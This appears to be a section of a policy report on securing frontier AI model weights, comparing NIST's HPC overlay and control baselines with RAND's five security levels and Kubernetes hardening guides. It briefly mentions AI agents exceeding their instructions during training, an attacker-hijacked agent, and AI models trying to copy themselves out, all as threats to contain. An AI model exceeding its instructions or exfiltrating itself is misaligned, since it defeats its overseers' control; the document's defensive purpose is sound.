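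The center has since helped write more specific guidance on a related subject, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing, including checking and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume work. The practices refer to specific parts of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, which makes them easier to apply than the July draft. They also fill a gap in that draft, in which Guo and Tomlinson call AI agents insiders but say little about containing them beyond mentioning sandboxes. But the guidance excludes actions that an attacker directs, so it doesn't cover the hijacked agent that Li and colleagues describe.

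By early December, NIST appears to have published neither the public comments on SP 800-239 nor a revised version.

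## Is a moderate baseline enough to protect frontier models?

NIST built its HPC overlay on the moderate baseline, the middle of its three standard sets of controls. Whether that is enough for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, depends on how much harm a theft would do and who might attempt it.

### What "moderate impact" means

US agencies rate each system by the harm that would follow if it lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, the expected harm is limited for low impact, serious for moderate impact, and severe or catastrophic for high impact. NIST says serious harm may include significant financial loss or injuries that aren't life-threatening. The organization can still do its main job, but much less effectively.

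The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. For example, a weather-forecasting supercomputer that holds only public data might rate low for confidentiality but high for availability. It would then need the high baseline throughout.

NIST chose the moderate baseline so that the overlay would suit a wide range of HPC systems, and it lets operators add more controls. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) also stress that the final version takes performance into account and is easy to adopt. Neither reason concerns the value of AI models. An agency has to rate its system before it picks a baseline, so an agency that rated its training cluster as high impact would start from the high baseline and could still use the overlay's HPC notes.

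Private companies don't have to rate their systems, but the same test is useful to them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It warns that someone who steals the weights can abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. A company that lost exclusive use of its model might suffer only serious harm. But if the model could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down hospital computers, people could die, so the company should rate confidentiality as high.

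### What the high baseline would add

myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 370 controls in the high baseline, 83 more than the moderate baseline's 287. The overlay already includes one of the 83, the limit on simultaneous sessions (AC-10). Several of the others would make a model harder to steal.

| Control | What it adds | Use on a training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2(12) | Monitoring of accounts for unusual activity | Noticing that a researcher's account has begun to read whole checkpoints |
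| AC-4(4) | Measures to stop encrypted traffic from evading flow controls | Catching weights that a thief encrypts before sending |
| AU-9(2) | Log storage on a physically separate system | Keeping records that an intruder in the management zone can't erase |
| CA-8 | Penetration testing | Trying to reach the checkpoints as an attacker would |
| SC-7(21) | Separate boundaries around chosen components | Isolating checkpoint storage from experiments |
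| SI-7(15) | Signature checks before software installation | Rejecting a training image that nobody approved |

Thiergart and colleagues use SI-7(15) for their rule that only signed code may run near the most sensitive models. The HPC overlay doesn't include that control.

Adopting the whole high baseline would be an expensive way to get these protections. Contingency planning accounts for 12 of the 83 extra controls, more than any other subject. One of them, CP-7(4), requires an alternate processing site that is ready to take over. For the example company, that could mean a second cluster of 8,192 GPUs, which wouldn't prevent theft of the weights and would add another place to steal them from. The company could instead keep the moderate baseline and add only the controls that protect the weights.

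SC-7(10), the control that best fits model theft, requires an organization to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of data) and to test its defenses regularly. NIST doesn't include it in any of the three baselines, so an operator could implement all 370 high-baseline controls without running those tests. SC-7(5), which is in both the moderate and high baselines, blocks network traffic that the operator hasn't approved. This helps, but a thief may still be able to send data through an approved connection.

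NIST states in its assumptions that neither the moderate nor the high baseline addresses insider threats or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. Organizations that face either probably need additional controls. NIST (2025) updated its control catalogue in August 2025 but left the baselines unchanged.

### RAND's five security levels

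RAND bases its security measures on the attackers they need to stop. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It then estimated how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker. Each security level (SL) is meant to stop one more category than the level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example measures |
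|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outbound data; confidential computing where available |
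| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections, in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as estimated minimums that security teams can adapt, and doesn't certify anyone against them. The upper levels are the least certain. The experts broadly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but agreed much less about states, whose attacks often stay secret.

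RAND's list for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, includes NIST's SP 800-171 or an equivalent. SP 800-171 sets requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and NIST derived it from the moderate baseline. The HPC overlay is built on the same baseline, so its foundation roughly matches one item on RAND's SL3 list. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that followed only the overlay would probably be near SL2, ahead of it in some respects and behind in others.

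RAND's 2024 levels cover only the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues later widened the scale to include protecting research software and secret methods, preventing sabotage, and defending against AI models that try to copy themselves out. They describe the attackers at SL5 as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

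*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five levels to the techniques that make models better. It lists 44 ways to steal them, some as simple as a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Its main remedy is to divide knowledge among staff so that few people know a complete method. Limits on outbound data are much less effective at protecting an idea that an employee can remember than at protecting terabytes of weights.

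Attackers may also improve. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level and warns that AI will increasingly help less well-funded attackers. A company that chose SL3 because it assumed only states could carry out a certain attack would have to recheck that assumption as models improve.

### What developers say about their own security

Leading developers already plan for attackers that NIST's baselines leave out. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and many insider threats, but not state operations aimed specifically at the company, which makes it close to SL3. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights.

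Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework linked its security recommendations to RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for future models that could substantially help with cyberattacks and SL4 for those that could fully automate AI research. The framework didn't state what level the company had reached.

No leading developer appears to have published a rating of its own security on RAND's scale in 2026, but their staff have helped define the top level, SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, in their draft, while noting that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which suggests they aren't operating at that level yet.

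### How RAND's measures compare with the overlay

The table compares some of RAND's measures with the closest controls in NIST's catalogue.

| RAND measure | Level | Closest control | What the draft overlay provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside security reviews | SL2 | CA-2(1) | Close match: assessors must be independent but may work for the organization |
| Hardware security keys for sensitive access | SL2 | IA-2(1), IA-2(2) | Partial match: multi-factor authentication at entry, with no particular method |
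| Logs of all sensitive interactions | SL2 | AU-2, AU-3 | Partial match: low priority for the zones that hold weights |
| No weights sent over unencrypted channels | SL2 | SC-8(1) | Partial match: operators may leave internal traffic unencrypted |
| Comparison of systems with a trusted configuration | SL3 | SI-7(1) | Close match for system software, but not for users' code or checkpoints |
| Approval of sensitive access by several people | SL3 | AC-3(2) | Gap: the control is in no baseline |
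| Decoys that reveal intruders | SL3 | SC-26 | Gap: the control is in no baseline |
| Access to weights only through restricted software | SL3 | None | Conflict: users may run their own code |
| Hardware limits on outbound data | SL4 | SC-7(10) | Gap: the control is in no baseline |

The overlay helps most with general security work, such as assessments and checks of system software, and least with protecting model weights. A shared supercomputer may hold thousands of datasets, and its operator often can't tell which are valuable. An AI company knows which files a thief would want, so it can set much stricter rules for them than for the rest of the cluster.

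Some of the gaps are easy to close. The company could require two people to approve any export of weights, which wouldn't slow the GPUs. It could also give each node a decoy credential that appears to open the checkpoint bucket. No real job would use the credential, so any attempt to use it would reveal an intruder.

Restricting access to the weights takes more work. Training code has to read and change them, so a restricted interface can't fully replace direct access. But many researchers who test an unfinished model only need its answers. The company could let them send prompts through an internal service without giving them a copy of the weights.

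### Guidance for containers and Kubernetes

CM-6 requires operators to choose secure settings for their software, and the draft overlay adds no HPC-specific notes to this control. Operators of a Kubernetes cluster can find suitable settings in three US government documents.

The oldest is SP 800-190, NIST's container security guide, published in September 2017. It covers images, registries, orchestrators such as Kubernetes, running containers and the host operating system, so it is useful for the registry and build pipeline, which the overlay doesn't discuss. SP 800-190 also recommends keeping containers of different sensitivity on different machines, which supports giving the main training run its own nodes. But NIST wrote the guide for general business applications, so an AI company has to look elsewhere for advice on GPUs and RDMA.

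The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their *Kubernetes Hardening Guidance* in August 2021 and revised it in 2022. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends scanning containers for vulnerabilities, separating networks, using strong authentication and firewalls, and reviewing Kubernetes settings periodically. The guidance helps with the API server, the part of the example cluster that fits NIST's zones least well. Its advice on separating networks isn't enough on its own for a training cluster, because ordinary firewalls don't control RDMA.

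The Defense Department's Security Technical Implementation Guide for Kubernetes is the most detailed. The department first released it in 2021 and has revised it since, so operators should download the current version. The guide lists settings for the API server, the etcd database and the kubelet, each with a pass-or-fail test. The overlay has nothing as specific. However, many of the tests inspect files on the control plane's servers, and customers of a managed Kubernetes service can't open those files.

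The guide also isn't tuned for HPC. As Lee reported, federal operators want an HPC version. Until one exists, operators have to decide for themselves which settings to relax for the privileged pods that GPUs and fast networks often need.

These documents cover the cloud account above the cluster in much less detail, though someone with a single credential for that account may be able to copy every disk. FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses cloud services, fills part of this gap with its own low, moderate and high baselines, which also come from NIST's catalogue. A company could choose a provider with a high authorization, but that assessment covers the provider's side, so the company would still be responsible for its own users and permissions.

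### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is also developing control overlays for AI itself, which could fill a different gap, because the HPC overlay treats model weights like any other user data. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, the new overlays will cover components such as training data and model weights. One of the five proposed overlays is for AI developers, and the other four cover the use of generative models, predictive models, single AI agents and groups of agents.

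The work is behind schedule. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to publish the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, for predictive models. The project page listed nothing newer when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026 to change the project's name, so frontier developers have no draft of the overlay most relevant to them.

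The new overlays may not settle how strong the controls should be either. In the January outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the AI system is moderate impact and that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. If NIST assumes the same in the developers' overlay, companies with frontier models will again have to choose additional controls themselves. The developers' overlay, like the HPC overlay, is voluntary.

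### Would a stricter overlay protect more?

A moderate overlay that operators follow may protect more than a strict one they avoid. If NIST required a control that made a supercomputer too slow to use, operators would request an exception or ignore the rule, and they might stop taking the other controls seriously. RAND's advice for SL2 offers some support for this view, because RAND puts the latest industry practices and the removal of blind spots first and recommends starting with the most common attacks. Many supercomputers also hold nothing that would justify a major state operation.

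The strictest rules are very burdensome. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each enclave that holds weights in a single building. Any transfer too large for the enclave's slow outbound connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible, and list it as an open question. A company whose plans depended on two sites might reject the whole standard because of this one rule.

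Each of the HPC overlay's exceptions has a good reason on a shared scientific machine, but a patient intruder can benefit from all of them at once. Someone who takes over a researcher's session on a machine that uses every exception may never have to log in again, can reach other nodes without a second factor, and leaves the fewest traces in the zones that hold the weights.

The case for starting with a moderate overlay is convincing, but it doesn't justify a frontier developer going no further. Speed is a fair objection to scanning petabytes of files or logging every event on a thousand nodes, but not to exfiltration tests, two-person approval, decoys or separate storage for logs. A company could add these measures while keeping the exceptions its training run needs, which would bring it closer to SL3.

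The company couldn't reach SL5 just by adding controls from NIST's catalogue, because some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and that vendors don't claim their commercial designs can withstand physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.
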